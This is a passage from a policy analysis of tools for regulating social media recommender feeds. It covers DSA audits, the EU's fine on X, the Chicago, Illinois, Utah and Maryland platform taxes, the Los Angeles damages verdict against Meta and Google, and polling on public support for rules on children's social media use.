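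Auditors also have commercial reasons to be lenient. The platform chooses and pays the firm, and may already be one of its financial audit clients. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, cited by Fabbri, argue that platforms could pick whichever auditor sets the easiest benchmarks. After the first round, a platform comparing the two firms would have good reason to prefer EY.

TikTok's poor audit result had little visible effect. In its official response, the company promised to complete its assessment of the relevant systems and to add or strengthen controls "as appropriate", repeating the same sentence for several of the provisions it had failed. The Commission charged TikTok over its user controls in November 2026, more than two years after KPMG's report, but there is no public sign that the audit prompted the charge.

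Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors create simulated users, let them watch and like videos, and measure how the feed responds. This is close to Cen and Shah's paired test, and it would catch a setting that does nothing. However, *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits of this kind were hard to reproduce and that their findings held only briefly, so an auditor would have to repeat the test often.

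### The €120 million fine on X

Article 40 of the DSA gives eligible researchers two routes to platform data. They can get data that is already public, such as posts and their view counts, and since late October 2025 they can also get internal data if a national regulator approves their project. Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms* describes the rules for internal data as covering 19 very large platforms. Article 39 adds a library of advertisements that anyone can search, showing who paid for each ad and whom it targeted.

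On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking these rules and another on deceptive design. It was the first non-compliance decision under the DSA (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)* lists €45 million for the blue checkmarks, €40 million for blocking researchers and €35 million for the advertisement library.

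The Commission kept the 183-page decision confidential, but a US House of Representatives committee released it in January 2026. Fabbri's *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (2026) describes the decision's evidence.

X's ad library was slow by design. Users had to pick one country, one advertiser and a period, and could not search by the content of an ad. Every request took 3 minutes and 20 seconds, even if it returned nothing, because the tool ran exactly 100 checks of two seconds each. Requesting the records of 1,000 advertisers in all 27 member states, one after another, would have taken more than 62 days. A study by a French research institute also found that the library contained only 58% of the ads seen by a sample of French users, a finding the Commission's own work later supported.

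Researchers also struggled to get data from X. It approved no applications before 26 January 2024, and by May 2024 it had rejected 95.8% of them, some only because the applicant was based outside the EU. The free version of its data service provided 1,500 posts a month, about as many as X's algorithm considered for a single user's feed in the code it published in 2023. The commercial version cost up to $5,000. X's terms also barred researchers from collecting public posts themselves with automated tools.

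The checkmark case was the only one that directly involved ranking. Twitter had used the blue mark for accounts whose identity it had confirmed. X sold the mark to subscribers and ranked their replies higher. To find out what the mark now meant, a user had to go through three clicks, a pop-up and a separate help page.

### What X did next

X appealed the decision to the EU's General Court in February 2026 but also drew up the compliance plan it required. It has renamed the blue checkmarks from "verified" to "premium", according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). The new name removes the false suggestion of an identity check but does not by itself change the higher placement of subscribers' replies.

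The plan for the other two breaches goes further. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X promised better search and faster responses in its advertisement library, free data for eligible researchers, quicker decisions on applications, and an end to its contractual ban on researchers collecting public posts. An outside auditor will check the changes. The Commission accepted the plan in July 2026, although the Board for Digital Services, which represents the national regulators, had called it insufficient, mainly because of the audit measures. X has six months to carry it out. If it meets that deadline, researchers will have waited about 40 months from the start of the duty for the access that the DSA promised them.

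The appeal continues. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X in court. The Commission says it has plenty of evidence and will defend the fine.

Other platforms have had similar problems with these rules. TikTok received a preliminary finding about its ad library in May 2025 and avoided a fine by making binding commitments. It will show each ad as it appeared in users' feeds, include the links and update the library faster, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok made it too burdensome for researchers to request public data.

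### Publishing the ranking code

X has also published its ranking code, which no law required. After the first release, in 2023, readers found labels in the code that recorded whether a post's author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk. The company deleted them within hours, saying it had used them only to collect statistics.

The code has also helped researchers, since Li and Gao needed the structure of the real formula to simulate alternatives to it. But even a complete formula would leave out much of what decides a feed, because the predictions come from a trained model that draws on each user's private history. Somebody who has the code and the formula's weights, but not the trained model and the user data, can work out which of two posts would rank higher if the predictions were known, but not what a 15-year-old in Lyon saw last night or whether X shows more posts from one party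 than another. Leerssen adds that users shape the result through what they post and click, so the same code can produce very different feeds in two countries.

A large sample of real feeds is more useful than the recommender's code for studying what users are exposed to. Gauthier and colleagues measured the political slant of X's algorithm with a browser extension, and their method would have worked just as well if X had published nothing.

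### Evidence for other tools

Some researchers would say that user notices are a poor test of disclosure, because disclosure mainly produces evidence for regulators and courts. The fine on X supports this view. Outside researchers tested X's advertisement library, the Commission used their study, and X agreed to rebuild the library. Fabbri points out that anyone could have reproduced most of the evidence without access to X's confidential information.

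However, €75 million of X's €120 million fine was for withholding data, and the rest was for a misleading label. The evidence showed that X had disclosed too little, and the case did not require proof of its feed's effects. Fabbri doubts that the same methods would be enough to prove that TikTok's feed is addictive.

The Commission's February 2026 charge against TikTok is a better example because it concerned the feed itself and relied partly on risk assessment reports that the DSA required the company to write. The Commission had other evidence, so it is hard to say how far the case would have progressed without the reports.

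Much of the most revealing evidence about feeds came from lawsuits and a leak rather than from disclosure rules. Lawsuits revealed the figures on Instagram's break reminder and TikTok's 60-minute prompt, and in 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked the documents that started much of the debate about engagement-based ranking. The companies had written these documents for their own use, whereas they write published risk reports knowing that a regulator will read them. The more often regulators use such reports as evidence, the more reason companies have to keep them vague. Fabbri found that Instagram's report gives no details of how its ranking features relate to particular risks.

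A power to demand internal documents partly avoids this problem, since a company needs accurate records to run its business. But the Commission does not normally publish the documents it collects, so researchers and private groups can't use them to build their own cases.

Enforcement can also work without disclosure when the breach is visible on the screen, as in the Bits of Freedom case. According to Fabbri's analysis of the X decision, Meta has since changed the interface in the Netherlands and, on appeal, dropped its complaints about that part of the ruling.

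### What disclosure costs

Disclosure is cheap for the largest platforms. The DSA charges them an annual supervision fee of at most 0.05% of their worldwide net income. The first round raised about €45 million in total. For Meta, which made a profit of about $62 billion in 2024, the ceiling is about $31 million, or 0.02% of that year's revenue. Meta and TikTok still challenged the fee in court. In September 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had set the calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act, but it left the fees in place while the Commission corrected this.

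The DSA does not require platforms to publish what they pay their auditors. A deliberately high guess is €6.25 million per platform, assuming 50 specialists each work 125 days at €1,000 a day. That would be trivial for YouTube but a heavy expense for Wikipedia, which runs on donations and has enough EU users to fall under the same rules. A platform without profits owes no supervisory fee, but an audit costs much the same whatever the platform earns.

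X's conduct suggests that these sums are not platforms' main concern. The delay X built into every search of its advertisement library saved it little or no money but made it much harder to find out who was advertising to whom. Fabbri suspects that large platforms worry more about outsiders learning how they work than about fines of this size.

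## Taxes, fees and damages in operation

The first round of the DSA's supervision fee raised about €45 million from the largest platforms. Chicago alone expects to collect nearly as much from social media companies in 2026, and several US states have also passed taxes on them. Lawmakers often justify these taxes by citing harm to young people. But a tax gives a platform a reason to change its feed only if a different ranking lowers the bill, so its effect on the feed depends more on what is taxed than on how much money it raises.

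### Chicago's charge per user

Since 1 January 2026, a social media company with more than 100,000 users in Chicago has owed the city 50 cents a month for each user above that number. Chicago calls this the Social Media Amusement Tax because it extends an old tax on shows, circuses and sports. In June the city raised its 2026 revenue forecast from $31 million to $49.2 million (Stapleton, *Social media platforms challenge Chicago tax; Pritzker confident in statewide plan*, 2026). By December it expected $48.6 million (WTTW News, *Johnson's Proposed Budget Spends $66.2M*, 2026). At 50 cents a month, the December forecast implies about 8.1 million taxable users in an average month, or three for each of Chicago's 2.7 million residents.

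The trade group NetChoice sued in March, and the city put all of the 2026 revenue in reserve in case it lost. Mayor Brandon Johnson's proposed budget for 2027 would spend $66.2 million of the tax revenue, mostly on public health, and keep $31.2 million in reserve. If the courts rule against the city, it may have to return money it has already spent. The next hearing is due on 8 December.

How a platform ranks content has almost no effect on the tax it owes Chicago. In the City of Chicago's *Defendants' Memorandum in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the city's lawyers stress that the amount depends on the number of users, "not the volume of data collected". A company owes 50 cents for each resident who uses its service in the city that month, even if they open the app only once. A platform could switch everyone to a chronological feed, lose a third of their viewing time and still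 owe the same tax, as long as each of them opened the app once a month.

For light users, the tax even gives the platform a slight incentive to increase viewing. If a minute of viewing earns 2 cents, as in the worked example earlier, someone who watches for less than 25 minutes a month brings in less than the tax, so the platform gains if that person watches more or stays away altogether. The effect is probably tiny, because the tax is $6 a year per user and Facebook earned more than $200 per user in the United States and Canada in 2023.

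The tax covers only companies that collect or use consumer data beyond contact details, and it excludes sites whose own staff individually create or select substantially all the content. A platform could therefore avoid the tax by keeping almost no data about its users or by having editors choose every post, but neither is realistic for a service built on millions of users' posts. A platform that stopped profiling but still kept a record of which accounts each user follows would probably owe the full amount.

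### The Illinois user fee

Illinois will charge a similar fee statewide from 1 January 2027. EisnerAmper's *Illinois Enacts Statewide Social Media Platform Fee* (2026) lists the monthly rates as 10 cents for each Illinois user between 100,000 and 500,000, 25 cents for each one between 500,000 and 1 million, and 50 cents for each one above that. A platform with 1 million Illinois users would owe $165,000 a month, and one with 5 million would owe $2.165 million a month.

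Illinois expects its social media fee to raise $200 million a year, according to WTTW News' *Tech Group Sues Illinois Over Social Media, Digital Ad Taxes* (2026). Eight platforms with 4.8 million Illinois users each would together pay about that much. Chicago users count towards both the state and city charges, so the largest platforms could owe up to $1 a month for each Chicago user.

The fee does not depend on ranking either. Illinois lawmakers addressed feeds in a separate bill, passed on the same day as the budget. The bill would make social media apps adjust features such as algorithmic feeds for under-18s, using an age that parents set on the device, according to NPR Illinois' *Illinois bill limits how social media companies can target feeds to children* (2026). No member of either chamber voted against it in the final votes.

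Counting users should be much easier than counting harmful minutes, but the law has no detailed rules on who counts as an Illinois user or how a platform should count them. Techdirt's *Illinois' Social Media Tax Is A Modern Stamp Act* (2026) quotes a newspaper editorial on whether someone changing planes at a Chicago airport would count, and whether the definition of a platform includes hiking apps and dating services. Techdirt also argues that the fee in effect forces companies to track where their users are. Mistakes could be expensive, since a platform that does not pay owes an extra 100% of the unpaid fee every month until it does.

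### Taxes on targeted advertising

The Illinois budget also created a 10% tax on receipts from targeted advertising, again from January 2027. EY's *Illinois budget includes new social media and digital taxes* (2026) explains that the tax covers automated ads that use personal information about the people who see them, sold by firms with more than $1 million a year in such receipts in Illinois. News media's own sites are exempt. Lawmakers expect it to raise between $200 million and $800 million a year, so they evidently know little about the size of the market.

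This tax depends on profiling, but only on profiling used to target ads. A platform could avoid it by matching ads to the video on the screen instead of to the person watching, though this would pay only if such ads earned more than 90% of what targeted ads earn. The platform could still keep its personalised feed unchanged. A platform that stopped profiling for the feed but not for the ads would still owe the tax.

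Utah's tax, also due to start in January 2027, has a similar target. Its rate is 4.7%, according to PwC's *Utah enacts targeted advertising tax beginning January 1, 2027* (2026). The Better Utah Institute says the bill covers ads that are bought through bidding, use individual data profiles and let viewers interact with them, for instance by clicking a link. The tax applies only to companies that get at least half their revenue from such ads.

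Utah's 4.7% tax applies to a company's worldwide revenue from targeted ads multiplied by Utah's share of worldwide views of those ads, according to the Sales Tax Institute's *Utah Expands Digital Tax Base with New Targeted Advertising Tax* (2026). Suppose the average ad earns 1 cent per view worldwide but 4 cents in Utah. The company then pays 4.7% of 1 cent on a sale of 4 cents, an effective rate of about 1.2%. Large platforms earn far more per user in the United States than elsewhere, so the real burden is probably well below 4.7%.

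Of the US taxes, Utah's comes closest to taxing attention, because a platform whose feed held people for less time would show them fewer ads and owe less tax. But in this example, the platform would lose 4 cents from ads to save about a twentieth of a cent in tax.

| Tax | Base and rate | Expected revenue | Legal position | What lowers the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 50 cents a month per user above 100,000 | $48.6 million in 2026 | In force, lawsuit pending | Fewer users |
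| Illinois user fee | 10 to 50 cents a month per user above 100,000 | $200 million a year | Starts January 2027, lawsuit pending | Fewer users |
| Illinois ad tax | 10% of receipts from targeted ads | $200 million to $800 million a year | Starts January 2027, lawsuit pending | Ads that use no personal data |
| Utah | 4.7% of Utah's share of targeted ad revenue | – | Starts January 2027, lawsuit pending | Fewer or untargeted ads |
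| Maryland | 2.5% to 10% of digital ad revenue | $250 million a year | Struck down in August 2026 | Less ad revenue |

### Why Maryland lost

Maryland passed the first US tax on digital advertising in 2021 to help pay for schools. Companies with more than $100 million in worldwide revenue paid 2.5% on ads shown in the state, and the rate rose with revenue to 10% at $15 billion. On 14 August 2026 the Maryland Tax Court struck the tax down in cases brought by Apple, Google and the streaming service Peacock.

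The court relied mainly on the Internet Tax Freedom Act, a federal law that stops states and cities from taxing online commerce if they do not tax similar services offline. WGAU's *Maryland tax court voids digital ad tax* (2026) reports that the court saw little difference between digital ads and ads in print or on billboards, which Maryland did not tax. The court also objected that Maryland based the tax on companies' worldwide revenue, which in its view broke the constitutional rules on interstate commerce and due process. In one of the three cases, it found that an exemption for broadcast news violated the First Amendment, according to PwC's *Maryland Tax Court finds digital advertising tax invalid in three refund cases* (2026).

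Maryland has to refund what the three companies paid for 2022, with interest. *Maryland Digital Ad Tax Rulings Shift Debate to What Comes Next* (TaxProf Blog, 2026) reported that the state was expected to appeal and that the ruling does not bind other states. Two critics of the Illinois taxes still expect Illinois courts to agree with the ruling (Talamonti, *Maryland ruling may impact new Illinois taxes*, 2026). One of them, Jared Walczak of the Tax Foundation, thinks some of the arguments are even stronger against the Illinois user fee because its wording is so broad.

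### The legal case for a tax that ignores the feed

Chicago has a better defense under the Internet Tax Freedom Act than Maryland did. Maryland taxed digital ads, which resemble billboards. Chicago argues that social media has no offline equivalent, so the city isn't leaving one untaxed. NetChoice replies that the Act protects online services even if they have no offline equivalent. The city says the only support for that reading is one congressman's comment when the law first passed.

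NetChoice also argues that state law does not authorise the tax, that the tax singles out media companies because of their content, and that a student who lives in both New York and Chicago could be taxed twice if New York copied it. On state law, the city points to an Illinois court that allowed it to tax cable television as an amusement, although cable carries news too. On double taxation, it replies that each city would tax use within its own borders.

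The free speech argument matters most for feeds. The city relies on a 1991 Supreme Court decision, *Leathers v. Medlock*, which allowed Arkansas to tax cable television while exempting newspapers. Under that decision, a tax on media companies is suspect if it singles out the press, falls on a small group of speakers or depends on what they publish. The city's lawyers argue that its tax does none of these because it depends on how a company does business. In June 2026 the city council deleted exemptions for news sites and some community groups, which NetChoice had attacked as based on content. The Illinois ad tax still exempts news media, and Maryland lost one of its cases over that kind of provision.

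This defence works for Chicago largely because its tax does not depend on what the feed shows. A Pigouvian tax on harmful posts would have to depend on their content, so it would lose that protection. Techdirt argues that Governor J.B. Pritzker has already weakened the case for the Illinois fee by presenting it as a way to protect children and punish technology companies. Lawmakers who want their tax to survive therefore have good reason to say that its only purpose is to raise money.

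Chicago's argument could probably also support a charge on minutes, such as the one Carnovale and Ramirez propose, or a charge for using a person's viewing history to rank their feed, because both would apply whatever the posts contained. None of the US taxes described here charges for either. A California bill to tax automated advertising failed in 2026, according to CalTax's *Court Strikes Down Maryland's Digital Advertising Tax* (2026).

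States could also make their taxes legally safer by broadening them. Washington extended its ordinary sales tax to advertising services in October 2025, at 6.5% plus local rates, according to PPC Land's *Illinois passes 10% targeted ad tax and social media fees*. Even that tax is being challenged in court, and a broader tax gives platforms less reason to change their feeds. The federal government has more freedom because the Internet Tax Freedom Act limits only states and local authorities. Romer suggested that either Congress or a state could adopt his progressive ad tax, but only a federal version would avoid the Act's limits.

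### Digital services taxes and who pays them

Several European countries tax the gross revenue of large digital companies. In 2019 France introduced a 3% tax on revenue from online marketplaces, targeted advertising and the sale of user data, which raises several hundred million euros a year. Austria has charged 5% on online advertising since 2020. The UK tax, which began in April 2020, took 2% of the revenue that search engines, social media and marketplaces earned from British users, and raised about £678 million in 2023–24. The US government has repeatedly threatened tariffs in response. Under all of these taxes, a platform that changes how it ranks its feed owes less only if the change reduces its revenue.

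In 2020 Google responded to the taxes by adding a surcharge to advertisers' bills, 2% for ads shown in the UK and 5% for ads shown in Austria, matching the tax rates. Advertisers may not have borne the whole cost, because they buy many of these ads in auctions and can lower their bids to allow for the surcharge. ITEP, a US tax policy institute, expects the cost of ad taxes to fall on some mix of advertisers, platforms and users. Still, Google's surcharge suggests that the quickest response to a small tax on revenue is to change the price rather than the product.

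The dispute over who pays extends to the American laws. The Utah Taxpayers Association, which sued over that state's tax in July 2026, says Utah residents would end up paying it. The tax's sponsor, Senator Mike McKell, told FOX 13 News, "We are taxing Big Tech" (*Utah sued over its new digital targeted advertising tax*). To recover a 10% tax in full, an Illinois platform would have to raise its ad prices by about 11%, an increase that local shops dependent on targeted ads would find hard to avoid.

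Illinois tried to protect users by banning platforms from recovering the user fee through prices or features that vary by location, and users can sue over violations. Platforms can still raise prices for advertisers or for all users nationwide. Maryland went further and barred companies from telling customers about its tax, but in 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that this violated free speech.

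### A discount for a different feed

A government could use a tax like Chicago's to subsidize changes in how platforms rank content. The city's brief quotes a Supreme Court decision that a tax exemption has "much the same effect as a cash grant". It also cites a 2009 Illinois ruling that let Chicago exempt small fine arts venues from its amusement tax while taxing adult cabarets. By the same logic, the city could waive the 50-cent tax for platforms that make a non-profiled feed the default.

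The waiver is probably too small an incentive. It would be worth $6 per user a year, less than 3% of what Facebook earned from a North American user in 2023. In one of the Meta election trials, removing reshared posts cut time on Facebook by about 5%. Showing posts in date order reduced time on the site far more. If advertising revenue falls in proportion to time spent, the waiver would not cover the loss from even removing reshares. A combined waiver from Chicago and Illinois, worth up to $12 a year, might just cover it.

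For now the money goes to programmes that deal with the consequences. Chicago's proposed budget would give its health department $41 million from the tax, and the department plans to reopen a mental health clinic. Utah has reserved its revenue for causes such as children's mental health, literacy and sport. These programmes may do a lot of good even if the feed doesn't change.

### The Los Angeles verdict

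Damages also put a price on harm, but a court sets it afterwards, based on what the platform did. In March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and Google liable for harm to a young woman who had used Instagram and YouTube heavily since childhood. Her case concerned the apps' design, including endless scrolling and autoplay, rather than particular posts, for which Section 230 usually protects platforms. The jury awarded her $6 million, half as compensation and half as punishment, and made Meta responsible for 70%. Both companies said they would appeal.

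Meta's $4.2 million share was about 13 minutes of its 2024 revenue. The verdict matters more as a guide to what similar claims might cost, because the case was a test for a large group of lawsuits. If one user in a million won $6 million each year, the expected cost would be $6 per user a year, the same as Chicago's tax. If one in 100,000 did, it would be $60. Unlike the tax, this cost falls if the platform removes the features that lead to claims.

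Damages are a much less precise signal than a tax rate, though. A jury decides whether a company harmed one person and does not say how much of the harm came from autoplay and how much from the ranking, so engineers cannot tell from the award what either feature cost the company. The company also pays years after the design decision. A platform that expects to win most cases, or to settle them cheaply, may find it more profitable to leave the feed unchanged.

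Damages also miss harm that is small for each person and spread across many. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of self-control problems at about 28 cents per unwanted hour, which is too little to sue over. A time tax could address such losses, while lawsuits are better suited to the rare cases in which someone becomes seriously ill.

It is hard to tell whether the verdict has changed any product. Meta's proposed settlement with US states came five months later and includes a two-hour limit for under-18s. If the court approves it, that limit would be much stronger than Instagram's earlier reminders. But the states had sued in 2023, so the verdict was at most one of Meta's reasons to settle.

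## Surveys: which tools the public accepts

Whether lawmakers pass more taxes and limits on feeds depends partly on what voters will accept. Since 2025, pollsters in many countries have asked about social media rules, but mostly about children's access and less often about how platforms rank posts, so some of the evidence on feeds is indirect.

### Rules for children

The Pew Research Center surveyed 9,750 US adults between 26 May and 1 June 2026 and found that 56% support banning social media for children under 16, 21% oppose a ban and 23% are not sure (Gottfried and Anderson, 2026, *Majority of Americans support banning social media for kids under 16*). Milder measures had more support, with 78% in favour of limiting the time minors spend on social media, up from 69% in 2023, and 85% in favour of requiring a parent's consent for a minor's account.

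These figures are hard to compare because Pew presented the ban as a rule and time limits as something social media companies might do. Some people who supported time limits may want Instagram to set them without wanting a law, so the 78% does not measure support for a mandate such as California's one-hour default.

In Canada, 75% of respondents to an Angus Reid Institute (2026) survey supported a full social media ban for under-16s, and 79% supported mandatory time limits for minors. In Britain, 72% of the 1,088 adults Ipsos (2026) surveyed in January backed a law that would use age checks to keep under-16s off the platforms. Support was 77% among Conservative voters, 75% among Labour voters and 71% among Reform UK voters. Across 30 countries, an average of 71% would keep children aged 14 and under off social media, six points more than in 2024, according to the Miami Herald's *Should kids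 use social media?*.

American parents of under-18s are more likely than other adults to support a ban (65% versus 52%), while Canadian parents are less likely to (70% versus 77%). Canadian parents whose oldest child is 16 or 17, and who have probably already let that child use the apps, support it least, at 62%.

### Choosing between a ban and narrower rules

A conjoint experiment can show which tool people prefer, unlike a poll that asks about one proposal at a time. It shows respondents pairs of packages with randomly varied features and estimates how much each feature affects their choices. *U.S. Public Opinion and Government Regulation of Foreign Social Media Apps* (2025) used this method with 1,494 Americans in November 2024 and found that geopolitical worries dominated their views on which foreign apps to ban. Its packages described apps rather than rules about ranking, so the experiment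 does not compare mandates, disclosure, taxes and nudges.

The UK government commissioned Savanta's *Children's Wellbeing Online* while it was considering a ban for under-16s. The survey covered panels of 5,010 parents and 9,017 people aged 10 to 21. Among parents, 76% agreed with a minimum age of 16 when asked about it on its own. When parents ranked three approaches, only 16% put a blanket ban first, while 44% chose a minimum age for the riskiest functions and 31% chose limits on time, such as curfews.

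By contrast, a YouGov poll for the British think tank IPPR found that the public preferred banning under-16s to forcing companies to remove features and content unsuitable for children, by 44% to 39%. Parents of under-16s preferred the ban by 54% to 36%. One possible reason is that both of Savanta's narrower options limit what the child can do, whereas YouGov's alternative relies on companies to clean up their own apps, and parents may doubt that they would.

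Savanta also put its questions on an open government website, where 39,116 parents chose to answer. Of these, 63% ranked the blanket ban first, almost four times the share in the representative panel. This gap is a good reason to discount results from other open consultations, including the European Commission's on the Digital Fairness Act.

When Savanta asked parents which design features do most to keep children online, 63% put recommender algorithms in their top three, ahead of autoplay (56%) and infinite scrolling (54%). Young people more often named endless scrolling (42%) and likes or comments (41%) than recommended content (36%). But when Savanta asked young people which functions to block for under-16s, the options were functions such as contact with strangers, location sharing and live streaming. The survey therefore shows that many people think recommender algorithms keep children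 online, but not whether they want a law to change them.

### When the rule reaches the respondent

Research on health policy suggests that people judge a rule partly by whether it restricts them. *Public acceptability of government intervention to change health-related behaviours* (Diepeveen, Ling and colleagues, 2013) reviewed surveys of attitudes to policies on tobacco, alcohol, diet and exercise. Support was greatest for the least intrusive measures, which are often the least effective, and for measures aimed at other people's behaviour.

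Polls on social media rules show the same pattern. In July 2026, Change Research asked 2,006 registered US voters about three rules for under-18s and then about the same rules for all ages (*Voters Back Some Digital Blue Laws for Minors but Not Others*, 2026). In Britain, a June Ipsos poll asked 1,082 adults about a social media ban for under-16s, with and without a burden on everyone else (*2 in 3 support social media ban for under-16s, though support softens*, 2026).

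| Rule | Support if it affects only minors | Support if it also affects adults |
|---|---|---|
| No social media from 10:30 p.m. to 6:30 a.m. (US) | 48% | 19% |
| No access to online pornography (US) | 75% | 50% |
| No social media on Sundays (US) | 25% | 15% |
| Age checks to ban under-16s (Britain) | 69% | 50% if everyone must upload an ID or credit card |

The young people in Savanta's panel were similarly divided. Among those aged 10 to 12, 18% supported a ban for under-16s, and 17% of those aged 13 to 15 did, but support was 40% among those aged 16 to 21, who would keep their accounts.

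Most US adults support age checks, but fewer are willing to show ID themselves. Pew found that 78% would support social media companies requiring people to verify their age. In January, Ipsos' *Future of Attention Survey* (2026) asked 1,120 US adults how they would be willing to prove their own age. Only 41% said they were likely to use photo ID, 35% a photo or video of their face and 21% a credit card. The most popular option was an email address (58%), which proves very little about age. The EU's proposed KIDS Act could meet the same reluctance, since adults whose age a platform can't confirm would get the minors' version of the feed.

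A duty on a platform may not feel like a restriction to its users. *Australians want tougher digital duty of care laws* (George, 2026) reports that 93% of Australian voters wanted the law to compel platforms to provide a safe online environment and block harmful content, 83% supported financial penalties, and half supported jailing executives. The poll came from the Australia Institute, a think tank that wants tougher rules, and the figures concern harm that almost nobody would defend. Users would notice a ban on profiling as soon as they opened the app, unlike duties such as better risk assessment, so support for the ban could fall as support for the curfew did.

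### Oversight, speech and party

Two US polls appear to contradict each other. Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on Social Media Regulation* (2026) found that 56% of 1,991 adults polled in November and December 2025 opposed a government role in overseeing or regulating major platforms, while 32% supported one. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,505 adults that ended on 3 August 2026 found that 61% favoured stronger oversight, according to The Next Web's *61% of Americans favour stronger social media oversight, poll finds*.

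Opinion may have shifted in between, especially because of the Los Angeles verdict in March, but wording probably explains much of the gap. *Three in five Americans favor stronger oversight of social media companies* (Lange and Rozen, 2026) describes the majority as supporting more rules for how the companies conduct business. A question about regulating platforms can instead make people think of their own posts. In the Ipsos survey on attention, only 17% said the federal government should be able to regulate political speech online without an emergency. The figure was 10% for opinions and 52% for disinformation.

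The public may therefore accept a rule on autoplay more readily than one that demotes hostile political posts. In YouGov's *Do you think social media companies should be required to make changes* (2026), which asked 6,457 US adults in February, 49% said platforms should be required to become less addictive. That is well above the 32% who supported a general government role, but not a majority.

The table shows support by party and age in the US polls. Pew groups independents who lean towards a party with that party. The youngest group is 18 to 29 for Pew and 18 to 34 for Change Research, and the oldest is 65 and over for both.

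| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Youngest | Oldest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban for under-16s (Pew) | 54% | 59% | 52% | 49% |
| Time limits for minors, set by companies (Pew) | 78% | 79% | 68% | 81% |
| Night curfew for under-18s (Change Research) | 41% | 57% | 38% | 50% |
| Government role in regulating platforms (Change Research) | 30% | 37% | 26% | 40% |
| Stronger oversight of companies (Reuters/Ipsos) | 71% | 62% | – | – |
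| Age checks to keep under-16s out (Reuters/Ipsos) | 69% | 74% | – | – |

Republicans are somewhat more willing to restrict children's use, but support for time limits is almost the same in both parties. Age matters more consistently than party. Younger adults, who use the apps most, are usually the least supportive. The under-16 ban is an exception because many people over 65 are unsure about it, though only 19% of them oppose it.

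### Disclosure, nudges and taxes

Disclosure is popular as a general idea. In the Ipsos survey on attention, 88% said companies should have to disclose when they use AI to make content, and 12% said they should not have to. Respondents had to pick one of the two statements, so the results don't show how many had no opinion. In Canada, 84% supported reports that let parents see how their children used social media. Neither question covered how platforms rank posts or whether people would read the disclosures.

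The broadest evidence on nudges predates the current laws and does not cover feeds. *Do Europeans Like Nudges?* (Reisch and Sunstein, 2016) surveyed people in Denmark, France, Germany, Hungary, Italy and the UK. Majorities supported most nudges of the kind democratic governments had adopted or were seriously considering, such as information on food labels. Support was lower in Hungary and Denmark, and party affiliation did not clearly predict it. Later surveys by Sunstein, Reisch and a colleague found similar majorities in most of eight other countries, though support was noticeably lower in Japan.

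These findings probably apply to reminders and adjustable time limits, which leave the choice to the user. They apply less well to a mandated default, which many users would see as a change to something they use every day. Defaults that protect children are more acceptable. In November 2024, Project Liberty (2024), a group that campaigns for data rights, surveyed 1,024 US adults and found support for requiring platforms to set children's privacy at the highest level by default.

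The closest comparison for taxes is climate policy. In their research review *What explains public support for climate policies?* (2016), Drews and van den Bergh reported that people prefer measures that reward good behaviour to ones that penalise bad behaviour, and that support also depends on how the government uses the revenue. Chicago's plan to reopen a mental health clinic and Utah's promise to spend its tax revenue on children may therefore increase public support for these taxes, even though neither plan changes what users see in their feeds.

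A tax on platforms differs from a carbon tax because voters don't expect to pay it themselves. Australians' support for fines suggests that charging the companies would be popular, and almost three quarters of Australians also supported a right to sue for compensation. But people may be less keen to charge companies that have broken no rule. If platforms passed the cost on to users, the tax would become more like a carbon tax.

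### Giving up a personalised feed, or paying for one

Wanting less harmful feeds is different from wanting less personalized ones. *Contesting personalized recommender systems* (2024) reports a survey from October and November 2022 that asked 6,217 people in Brazil, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US which of three feeds they would prefer.

- 37.8% chose recommendations based on what they had watched or read before.
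- 18.1% chose recommendations based on the choices of similar users.
- 19.4% chose content in random order.
- 24.7% did not know.

About one person in five would give up personalisation, or one in four of those with a preference. German respondents were the most willing and Brazilians the least. The odds of being willing also rose by about 2% per year of age, so a 65-year-old had roughly one and a half to two times the odds of a 25-year-old.

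People who thought social media was more harmful were no more likely than others to choose the random feed (odds ratio 1.04, margin of error 0.94 to 1.16, where 1 means no difference). People who were more concerned about privacy or more aware of how algorithms work were more likely to choose it, but only modestly. Campaigns about harm may therefore win votes for a law without making people more willing to accept a non-profiled feed.

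The 19.4% could be too low, because few platforms offer random order and more people might choose a feed of the accounts they follow, newest first. It could also be too high, because picking an option in a survey takes little effort, and the share of users who change a setting in a menu is usually far smaller. Australia may soon have better figures. Its parliament passed an online safety law that includes a choice over algorithms in November 2026, according to Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026). Under the plan the government announced in September, platforms would notify every user aged 16 or over and ask which feed they want as their default.

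People also like what the platforms offer now. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 70% called their time on the platforms fun, although 52% said they spent too much time scrolling. In the Ipsos survey on attention, 74% were willing to watch ads to get content free. The question didn't mention a price, so we can't tell how many would pay a few dollars a month. But the answers suggest a political limit on the taxes modeled by Acemoglu and colleagues and by Romer. Those taxes work by pushing platforms from advertising to subscriptions, and voters who support taxing Meta may support it much less when Instagram starts charging them.

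### Yang's guesses about the audience

Yang scored the audience at +1 on taxing and 0 on nudging. The +1 is plausible, given the Australian support for penalties, but none of these polls included a question about a tax, and support would probably depend on whether the question mentioned higher prices or subscriptions. The 0 looks too low. Reisch and Sunstein found majorities for most ordinary nudges, and 71% of the parents in Savanta's panel supported daily time limits for children on individual apps, although a strict limit is more than a nudge. Raising the 0 to +1 would lift nudging's total from +1 to +2, and it would stay in first place.

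The polls matter more for mandates, which Yang left out. Public support for rules that protect children is strong enough to justify the maximum audience score of +3. If the other groups scored mandates as they scored taxes, mandates would total 0, compared with −2 for taxes, which would put them ahead of training and taxing but behind nudging. Even near-unanimous public support would add only two points, and the total counts industry three times.

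## How industry and its allies resist: lawsuits, lobbying and trade pressure

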